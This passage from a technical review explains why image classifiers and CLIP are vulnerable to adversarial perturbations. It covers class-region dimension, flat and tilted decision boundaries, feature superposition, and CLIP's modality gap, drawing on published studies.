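Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the trained network. They define its perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9, which is the high-confidence part of the decision region. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class fastest. After each step they reset any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability passes 0.9.

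They estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio is (Σvⱼ)²/Σvⱼ², where the vⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so ratios very close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The number of samples the two-nearest-neighbour estimate needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its results for the networks are lower bounds.

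For CLIP, the manifold is the set of images whose cosine similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with a matching simple caption, and white noise reaches about 0.25.

| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: manifold | Participation ratio: photographs | Neighbour estimate: manifold | Neighbour estimate: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
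| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

In CLIP, the manifold for a caption of random letters had the same dimension as the manifolds for meaningful captions, and the samples for both looked like noise.

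Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to it. They support this with a toy model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so each of these contributes its full 1/6. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance R of that. In a simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for small d to about 50 for d = 3,072.

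The fall in distance depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. With R = 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would still be about 21.6 from a random point, hardly closer than another random point. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, not the volume they fill, so even a tiny ball has a ratio of 3,072. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is 14 times the standard ℓ₂ budget. The distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured in real networks are stronger evidence of closeness.

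These measurements covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from a noise image to the manifold grew from nearly 0 to about 600. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that people can recognise, including a deer from a manifold with a participation ratio of 80. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

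This is a correlation, and nobody had trained these networks to lower the dimension. One of them had a robust accuracy of 43% although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so substantial robustness is possible without a low dimension. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because standard networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give them 60–70%. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs of the class from a robust network's manifold, which may partly explain why that manifold is smaller and farther away.

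### Whether starting from noise inflates the dimension

A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/10⁶) ≈ 3,063. The figure for the standard CIFAR-10 network is almost the same. If a tiny change is enough to make the network classify a noise image as a cat, the samples keep the spread of the noise they started from. The result still shows that the "cat" region passes close to nearly every noise image, but samples that started elsewhere might give a different dimension.

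The robust networks are the paper's best control. Their samples also started from noise, yet some had participation ratios of 80 to 140, so starting from noise does not by itself force a high value. The random-letter caption is less informative, because noise starts would make its dimension high too. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from natural images and found slightly shorter distances to the manifold, strongly correlated with those from noise. They reported only distances for these starts, not dimensions.

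An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), uses random flat slices instead of noise. It cuts a slice through a training image of another class and searches the slice for an input that the network assigns to the target class. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. If slices of dimension s are just large enough for the search to reach a probability of 50%, the target region therefore has an effective dimension of about D − s. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for all ten classes, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough. The measure depends on the region's distance from the starting image as well as its size, so a nearby region scores higher than a distant one of the same size.

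This supports the finding that class regions have a high dimension, but not the link between dimension and robustness. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions, the opposite of the trend in the 18 networks. Both results can be right, because Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks and the study of the 18 networks did not test corruptions. But a high dimension cannot be a sign of fragility in general.

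### Counting the regions around an image

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimated how many regions surround a single image. A multi-attack is one perturbation that can be added to n different images to move each to its own target class, chosen in advance. Fort found such perturbations by gradient descent on the average loss over the n images. On a standard ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and 224 × 224 pixel images, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

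To turn this into a count, Fort assumes that each image is surrounded by N cells, and that the model is highly confident in some class within each cell. Suppose a perturbation moves every image into one of its surrounding cells. It hits the target class of any one image with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and all n targets with probability 1/Cⁿ. For one of the N cells to provide a solution, N must be at least about Cⁿ, or exp(n log C). With 100 images and 1,000 classes, that is about 10³⁰⁰ cells around each image.

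That number depends on treating the class at each image as an independent random draw. Suppose there are only two classes, and that the boundary near each of 100 images is flat and faces a direction at right angles to the other 99. An attacker can then build a perturbation from 100 components, one for each image, and choose every image's class separately. The formula gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, regions around each image, although there are only two. A space with thousands of dimensions contains far more than 100 such directions, so the success of multi-attacks does not show that the count is right.

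The result shows that the network is far from linear. In a linear classifier, the perturbation would shift the scores of all the images by the same amounts, so the attacker could not choose their classes freely. The perturbations were also larger than the usual budget of 8/255, so the estimate covers a wider neighbourhood than most attacks explore. It also does not establish whether cells of the same class are connected.

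Fort and colleagues had found that training on random labels lowers the dimension of the class regions. Multi-attacks still worked better on networks trained this way, so a lower dimension does not always mean more robustness. Averaging the outputs of several networks, however, reduced both the dimension and the number of images that one perturbation could control.

In one demonstration, Fort optimised two perturbations that span a plane through a photograph of a biplane, so that the network's classifications of 288 points in the plane formed a picture. The network classified the points that spelled "AGI" as a laptop and the background points as a daisy. The letters do not form a convex shape, so the "laptop" region that the plane cuts through is non-convex too.

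## Why flat boundaries are vulnerable too

A classifier with perfectly flat boundaries can still be easy to attack. The researchers who first described adversarial examples in neural networks, in 2013, suspected that extreme non-linearity caused them, and pictured rare pockets of wrong answers scattered densely through the input space. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were instead too linear, so that small changes to many input features could add up to a large change in the output. For such changes to cross a flat boundary, the boundary must also run close to the data, and later work offers two reasons why it might.

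### Many small changes add up

A linear two-class model computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose an attacker may change each of the n input numbers by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. This raises the score by e·Σ|wᵢ|, which equals e·m·n if the weights have an average absolute value of m. For a given m, the increase grows with n, even though no input number changes by more than e. If the input combines a soundtrack and a video, the increases from the two modalities add up.

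Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin flip decides each sign, the shift in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of e·√(Σwᵢ²), or e·m·√n when all n weights have size m. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker's signs shift the score by 0.96, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.017.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For non-linear networks, they used the gradient of the training loss at the image in place of the weights and took one step along the gradient's signs, which they called the fast gradient sign method. With the same change of 0.25 per pixel, a piecewise-linear network misclassified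 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training that network on images with random changes of ±0.25 only reduced this to 86.2%. When they varied the length of the step, the wrong answers occurred over long continuous ranges of lengths rather than in scattered pockets.

### Why noise rarely finds a nearby boundary

The geometry of a plane also explains why random noise must be much larger than an attack to cross the boundary. Let an image lie at distance r from a flat boundary, and let u be the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. Moving a distance t in a unit direction v brings the image closer by t(v·u), so it reaches the boundary when t = r/(v·u). Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it. For the other half, v·u is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, like the size of one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere, so the distance to the boundary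 is about r√d. That is 55r for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388r for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 photograph, a random step of length 10r crosses the boundary fewer than two times in 100 million.

An attacker can close much of this gap by searching only a small fraction of the dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker restricted to a random flat slice of m dimensions. The projection of u onto the slice has length about √(m/d), so the shortest successful change is about r√(d/m), or 10r when m is 1% of d. They compared this prediction with attacks on 1,000 images for each of four trained networks, using slices with 1/100 to 1/4 of the dimensions. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction.

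Fawzi and colleagues' theorem also covers curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very small. For slices with 1% of the dimensions, a ball of radius roughly 500r must fit against any point of the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. They could not measure this in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional sections, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries with two different classes met. The close match in distances is consistent with flat boundaries near photographs, but it doesn't prove that the curvature condition holds.

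The gap depends on the norm and on the weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved that for ℓ∞ noise it is a factor of about Σ|wᵢ|/√(Σwᵢ²), up to constants that depend on how often the noise must change the label. This factor ranges from 1, when the classifier uses a single pixel, to √d, when all weights have the same size. They extended the result to any boundary that lies between two close parallel planes near the image.

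These formulas give the ratio between noise and attack, not the distance r itself. If r is large, a classifier can have a ratio of 55 and still be robust to both. The ratio explains how an image can lie very close to a boundary without ordinary noise pushing it across, but not why it lies so close.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that high dimension alone does not bring the boundary close. The attacker's shift e·Σ|wᵢ| grows with n, but so does the score w·x of an ordinary image if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. When they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change that fooled a linear classifier on 99% of the digits stayed at about 0.16 per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues later found a consistent result for enlarged digits. The contributions of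 neighbouring pixels to the score add up just as the attacker's changes do. If these contributions partly cancelled, the score would grow more slowly than the attacker's shift, and more dimensions would help the attacker.

They also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted all pixels in the right half equally. An attacker must turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and people would also see that image as half-way between the classes.

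A flat boundary can come much closer to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the classes lie at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and x₂ always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. The rule "x₁ > 0" classifies every point correctly, and its boundary is at distance 1 from both classes. The rule "x₁ + 100x₂ > 0" is also always correct, because 100x₂ never exceeds 0.1 in size, so no test on ordinary data would distinguish the two rules. But the second boundary passes within about 0.01 of the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so an attacker can cross it by changing x₂ by about 0.01.

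Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the deviation angle δ between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. If the boundary passes through the midpoint of that line and the averages are D apart, each average lies (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary. In their example, the variance is 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs, but the distance from each average to the boundary can shrink by a factor of about six. The participation ratios that Salvatore and colleagues measured imply that photographs vary little in most directions, so a boundary between classes of photographs can tilt this way in many directions.

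Overfitting is one reason training might tilt a boundary. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise, a classifier with regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights) deviated by only 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the classifier's direction separated even the noise images and deviated by 87 degrees. Its adversarial examples had the faint, noise-like changes also seen in deep networks. On the handwritten digits, the angle ranged from 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 with the weakest, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate strength.

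Overfitting cannot be the only cause of tilting. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel by its variability before training, the test error improved slightly, to 1.2%, yet the deviation angle was 86 degrees. The rescaling magnified pixels near the edge of the image that almost never change. Tanay and Griffin also proposed that deep networks are subject to a non-linear form of tilting, which their linear experiments could not test. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

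### Superposition

A network's own compression can also tilt its boundaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition as representing more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than there are dimensions. This can work when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. In the paper's example, two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

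Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, wrote the internal vector as h = Σaᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. With directions of length 1, reading out feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is the interference. It is zero if the directions are at right angles, but they can't all be when there are more features than dimensions. On ordinary inputs, the interference stays small because most aᵢ are zero. But an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the readout by 0.5. Small changes add up as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

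They tested the idea on a task where the correct answer can always be computed. The input is k blocks of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network first compresses the input to m numbers, h = Wₑx, then scores each class c as w_c·h. Both steps are linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The score of class i exceeds that of class j by (w_i − w_j)·Wₑx. For a given ℓ₂ length, the input change that increases this difference most points along its gradient, Wₑᵀ(w_i − w_j).

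In the trained networks, the column of Wₑ for an input from class i pointed in nearly the same direction as wᵢ. The best attack for moving the prediction from class j to class k therefore changes that input in proportion to wᵢ·(w_k − w_j). Take three classes with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2, and one input for each. To move the prediction from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes the three inputs in the proportion −1, +1 and −1.41. The third input changes most, even though the true boundary between classes 1 and 2 does not depend on it. The network's boundary is flat but tilted 45 degrees from the true one. Since inputs in this task are usually zero, the tilt rarely causes errors on ordinary data.

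Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the direction the formula predicts. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match alone is weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because the formula is the gradient of the lead, and a gradient search would follow it in any linear network.

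The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, although the boundaries were still flat. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes cannot fully explain the drop, because robust accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions but only 31.0% for six classes in two.

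Superposition may also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. If two networks' feature layouts differ only by a rotation, the formula gives the same attack for both, because a rotation leaves the dot products between feature directions unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues varied the layouts by changing which inputs tended to occur together in training. With independent inputs, the layouts differed between training runs, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they correlated the inputs in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. With correlations that arranged all the classes in a fixed circular order, the layouts were nearly identical and transfer reached 98%.

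They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer of m numbers just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change pushed the score of every class except the original and the target, and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The results for CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, were as follows.

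| Width m of the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted pushes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Part of the high correlation follows from the design. With m = 2, two numbers determine all ten scores, so an attack that moves an image from one class to another must also move the other eight in a related pattern. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on corrupted images rose with m while accuracy under attack hardly did, and they conclude that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But relieving superposition in this layer did not make the networks robust. The attack removed about 80% of the correct answers at m = 2 and 85% at m = 10. Earlier layers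 may still have contained superposition, which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may be secondary in networks with ample capacity.

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis made the stronger claim, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's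 internal vectors from a few learned directions at a time, and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The error was lower in more robust versions. But adversarial training might make the vectors easier to rebuild for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not test whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

Less superposition could also be a by-product of robustness. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to pack together. The design made this outcome likely, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2 and the attack could change an input by roughly 1.

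### What irregular shape adds

Even when the nearest point on the boundary stays at distance r from an image, how the boundary bends affects how much of the image's surroundings lies on the other side. If the image's region is a ball of radius r centred on the image, the boundary is at distance r in every direction, so random noise works as well as an attack. If the other class occupies only a tiny ball at distance r, an attacker can still reach it, but random noise almost never will.

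In high dimensions, a boundary's curvature can be too slight to matter for an attack and still greatly change the effect of random noise. Suppose the boundary around a CIFAR-10 photograph is a sphere of radius 1,536r, with the photograph inside it at distance r from the surface. Within 5r of the nearest boundary point, the sphere departs from a flat plane by less than 0.01r. But a path from the photograph parallel to that plane, which would never meet a flat boundary, reaches the sphere after about 55r. That is also the typical distance at which random noise reaches a flat boundary.

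A strictly linear account also fails between an image and its adversarial version, because the network does not compute a single linear function there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and that the network was significantly more non-linear in the attack direction than in random ones. These findings are compatible with the broader argument that small changes add up, which requires only that the gradient keep roughly the same direction between the two images.

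A bent boundary can also face a different way near each image, which makes attacks specific to each image. Bending can protect images as well. A network with hidden layers can level off its score around the training images and change it only between them, whereas a linear score has the same slope everywhere. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their piecewise-linear digit classifier on attacked images, its error rate under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

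## The boundary in a shared image-text embedding space

CLIP's caption vectors act as the weights of a linear last layer, so the boundary between any two captions is flat in the embedding space. The user's wording of the captions determines where that boundary lies, and it is curved in pixel space because the image encoder is nonlinear.

### How training places images and captions

Contrastive training works on batches of N matching image-caption pairs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the steps for CLIP. The model scales every image and caption vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector xᵢ and a caption vector yⱼ is their cosine similarity. For each image, the model turns its N similarities into probabilities, and the loss for image i is

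−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ].

This loss is small when the image's own caption gets most of the probability. A second loss does the same for each caption across the N images, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It is the inverse of CLIP's learned scaling factor and ends training at 0.01, so a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.02 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

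Adding the same amount to all of an image's similarities to the captions leaves its loss unchanged, so the image only has to be closer to its own caption than to the others. This is consistent with the low similarity, about 0.3, between ordinary photographs and their matching captions.

Picking the most similar caption is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on the classes. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, for example, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) write each caption by inserting the class name into the template "A photo of a {class}".

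### A flat cut through the sphere

Let z be the image vector and t_a and t_b the vectors of captions a and b. The two captions tie when z·t_a = z·t_b, so the boundary is

z·(t_a − t_b) = 0.

This flat surface passes through the centre of the sphere and cuts it into equal halves. With more captions, each decision region is the overlap of several such halves. A straight segment between two image vectors leaves the sphere's surface, but scaling its points back to length 1 doesn't change which caption scores highest. The shortest arc between two vectors in a region therefore stays in that region.

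The distance from z to the boundary is the lead, z·(t_a − t_b), divided by the length of t_a − t_b. If the captions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, that length is √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.447. A lead of 0.02 then puts the image about 0.045 from the boundary, or 2.6 degrees along the sphere. With only these two captions, CLIP would assign caption a a probability of 88%. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between CLIP's image vectors, so the typical distance between two images is about 1.03.

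In pixel space, the boundary is the set of images x for which E(x)·(t_a − t_b) = 0, where E is the image encoder and t_a and t_b are the text embeddings being compared. Scaling the image embedding to length 1 does not bend the boundary, because the threshold is zero, but the encoder's other non-linear layers can bend it or split it into pieces.

The distance of 0.045 is therefore not a distance in pixels. If the lead falls by 0.04 per unit of ℓ₂ distance in pixel space, an attacker reaches the boundary with a change of length 0.5. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) points out that standard training losses shape the embeddings but do not directly constrain how they respond to small input changes. The paper tests 26 image encoders, including CLIP, on matching arrangements of simple shapes. Measures of how evenly the embeddings spread had almost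 no correlation with accuracy (about 0.1 or less), while a measure of the response to small input changes correlated with accuracy at 0.69. The paper does not test attacks, but an attack depends on the same response.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used gradient steps to alter an image or a sound so that its embedding had a higher cosine similarity to a target in another modality, such as an arbitrary text. The altered inputs ended up closer to their targets than naturally matching pairs are to each other, which is also true of the images in CLIP's perceptual manifolds. More than 99% of attacks succeeded against zero-shot classifiers built on two multimodal encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, under standard limits on perturbation size.

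### The user's wording moves the boundary

Rewording the captions changes t_a − t_b and so turns the boundary. In the example above, a turn of 2.6 degrees in the right direction would change the answer for the same image. A new template moves the boundary only if it shifts the two caption vectors differently.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the captions begin with "a photo of a" but misclassifies as a frog when they begin with "photograph of the". In bad cases, replacing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Part of the shift caused by rewording was the same for every caption, but part was along directions in which captions already differ from each other, and that part can rotate a decision boundary.

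### The modality gap

CLIP's image and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the sphere, even though training rewards similarity between matching pairs. Liang and colleagues discovered this and named it the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector, which was 0.82 for 5,000 pairs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

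Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between CLIP's image and caption vectors to the encoders' starting weights and the training loss. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. For example, vectors from a ResNet with random weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so a gap exists before training, and training preserves it. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and caption vectors towards each other, the loss rose. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. In a small simulation, closing the gap raised the loss only when some images lay closer to another image's caption than to their own.

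The gap also widened in two models trained from scratch at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary model, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, the caption vectors were rotated before training so that almost no gap remained, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the contrastive loss rather than to the difference between modalities, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues tested this idea with a single modality. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average vectors moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier separated the two encoders' vectors perfectly. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07.

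At very low temperatures, the loss for an image is roughly (a_max − a_own)/τ, where a_own is its similarity to its own caption and a_max is its highest similarity to any caption. If the encoders cannot rank every caption correctly, they can reduce this loss by making all the similarities more alike, without correcting any mistakes. Mager and colleagues argue that this makes the caption vectors cluster tightly, away from the image. Their argument would also explain why mismatched pairs mattered in the earlier simulation.

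*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists an imbalance of information in the training data as another of the competing explanations. For instance, one caption may fit many images. Chowers and colleagues object that for two images with the same caption, the loss is lowest when all three vectors coincide. This example is very small, so it shows only that a shared caption need not create a gap.

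### Two theorems about how the gap survives

Chowers and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to show why the gap persists. The gradient pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from all images. The push on a caption grows with S, the caption's total probability summed over the images. The average of S over all captions is 1.

The first theorem assumes that the images and the captions each start in a cluster much tighter than the distance between the two clusters. Training moves captions on the side nearer the images, where S is above 1, away from the images, and moves captions on the far side, where S is below 1, toward them. The same happens to the images, so both clusters flatten along the direction of the gap. The proof approximates the exponentials with straight lines, which is accurate only if the clusters are also small compared with the temperature.

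The second theorem starts from clusters that are flat in some direction, so that all images have the same coordinate a and all captions the same coordinate b. It also assumes that S equals 1 for every caption and every image from then on. Along this direction, the pull on a caption is proportional to a − b and the push to (a − b)(1 + S)/2, so they cancel because S = 1. The difference a − b therefore never changes, while training aligns the matching pairs in all other directions. In the end, every image differs from its caption by the same vector g, which is at right angles to all variation within either modality.

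The second theorem requires the clusters to be completely flat, but the first shows only that they begin to flatten. In simulations that moved the vectors freely instead of training an encoder, S came close to 1 only late in training. The account also assumes a gap at the start, so it doesn't explain how one opened between Mager and colleagues' identical encoders. A low temperature can apparently create a gap on its own, and separate starting cones make it larger.

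### Why a smaller gap can make answers more stable

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an image keeps its nearest caption when random noise shifts the caption vectors. They prove that if g is perpendicular to the variation within each modality, moving the images towards the captions along g raises this probability. The proof assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and leaves the captions' average in place. Such noise rotates the boundary between two captions about their midpoint, and a given rotation moves the boundary more at images farther from that midpoint.

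Suppose the image in the earlier example has similarities of 0.28 and 0.26 to the two captions, which puts it about 1.19 from their midpoint. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of both captions, then shift both back to restore the midpoint, the first caption's lead of 0.02 varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2 × 1.19 ≈ 0.017. The answer changes about 12% of the time. Closing a gap of 0.82 reduces the distance to √(1.19² − 0.82²) ≈ 0.86, and the answer changes only about 5% of the time.

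Under the same right-angle assumption, closing the gap does not reduce accuracy. Shifting all captions along g changes an image's squared distance to each of them by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same.

In real models, g is not exactly at right angles to the differences between captions. Chowers and colleagues therefore compute the main directions V in which the captions vary and remove the part of g that lies along them:

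g′ = g − VVᵀg.

They then shift the captions by g′ towards the images, which requires no retraining. They tested this shift on several pretrained models, using zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images. When they added random noise to the caption vectors, stability rose steadily as the gap closed, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also greatly improved stability when they rounded the embeddings to a limited number of levels, as engineers do to save memory. The shift closes little of the gap if g′ is much shorter than g, so they offer a variant for this case that gives up some accuracy for more stability.

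One experiment changed the input text itself by replacing the correct answers with equivalent ones and drawing new wrong answers. Closing the gap raised accuracy here too, although the effects of rewording do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

None of these experiments changed any pixels, and the exact version of the step cannot protect against attacks that do. It preserves the nearest caption for every possible image vector, so the classifier assigns the same label as before to every image, including adversarial ones. Protecting against pixel attacks requires changing the boundary or the encoder, as robust fine-tuning of CLIP does.

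### Whether the gap affects accuracy

Liang and colleagues found that changing the gap could improve zero-shot accuracy, but whether a larger or smaller gap helped depended on the dataset. A larger gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while a smaller gap raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5%.

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) trace such conflicts partly to researchers using "removing the gap" to mean different operations. In CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, they found that a single direction v accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors. Subtracting the images' average position along v from every image vector changed 27.07% of zero-shot predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.71% to 58.65%. It corrected 5.76% of all predictions but made another 7.82%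 wrong that had been right.

Subtracting a vector c changes the boundary to z·(t_a − t_b) = c·(t_a − t_b), which is still flat but no longer passes through the centre of the sphere. If captions did not differ along v, the right-hand side would be zero and no prediction would change. The right-angle assumption therefore fails often enough to matter, which is why Chowers and colleagues first remove the part of g that violates it. Sharma and Saxena instead subtracted the whole average vector of each modality and rescaled the results to length 1, which raised accuracy by 2.47 points.

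Changing the loss also gives mixed results. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a loss that swaps a share of the image and caption vectors in each batch. The loss then compares images with other images as well as with captions, so the model can no longer lower it simply by moving the two modalities apart.

| Fine-tuning method | Gap | Zero-shot accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
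|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| 1% of vectors swapped | 0.12 | 61.1% | 54.0% |
| 5% of vectors swapped | 0.08 | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| 50% of vectors swapped | 0.05 | 55.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of the vectors reduced the gap and improved accuracy, but the methods that closed it further did worse, so the size of the gap alone does not predict accuracy. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which zero-shot accuracy depended more on how evenly the embeddings spread over the space, while closing the gap mainly helped retrieve matching images and captions.

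*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) found that the success of some attacks depends on an altered image's position along the gap direction as well as its similarity to the target.

### The shape of CLIP's embedding space

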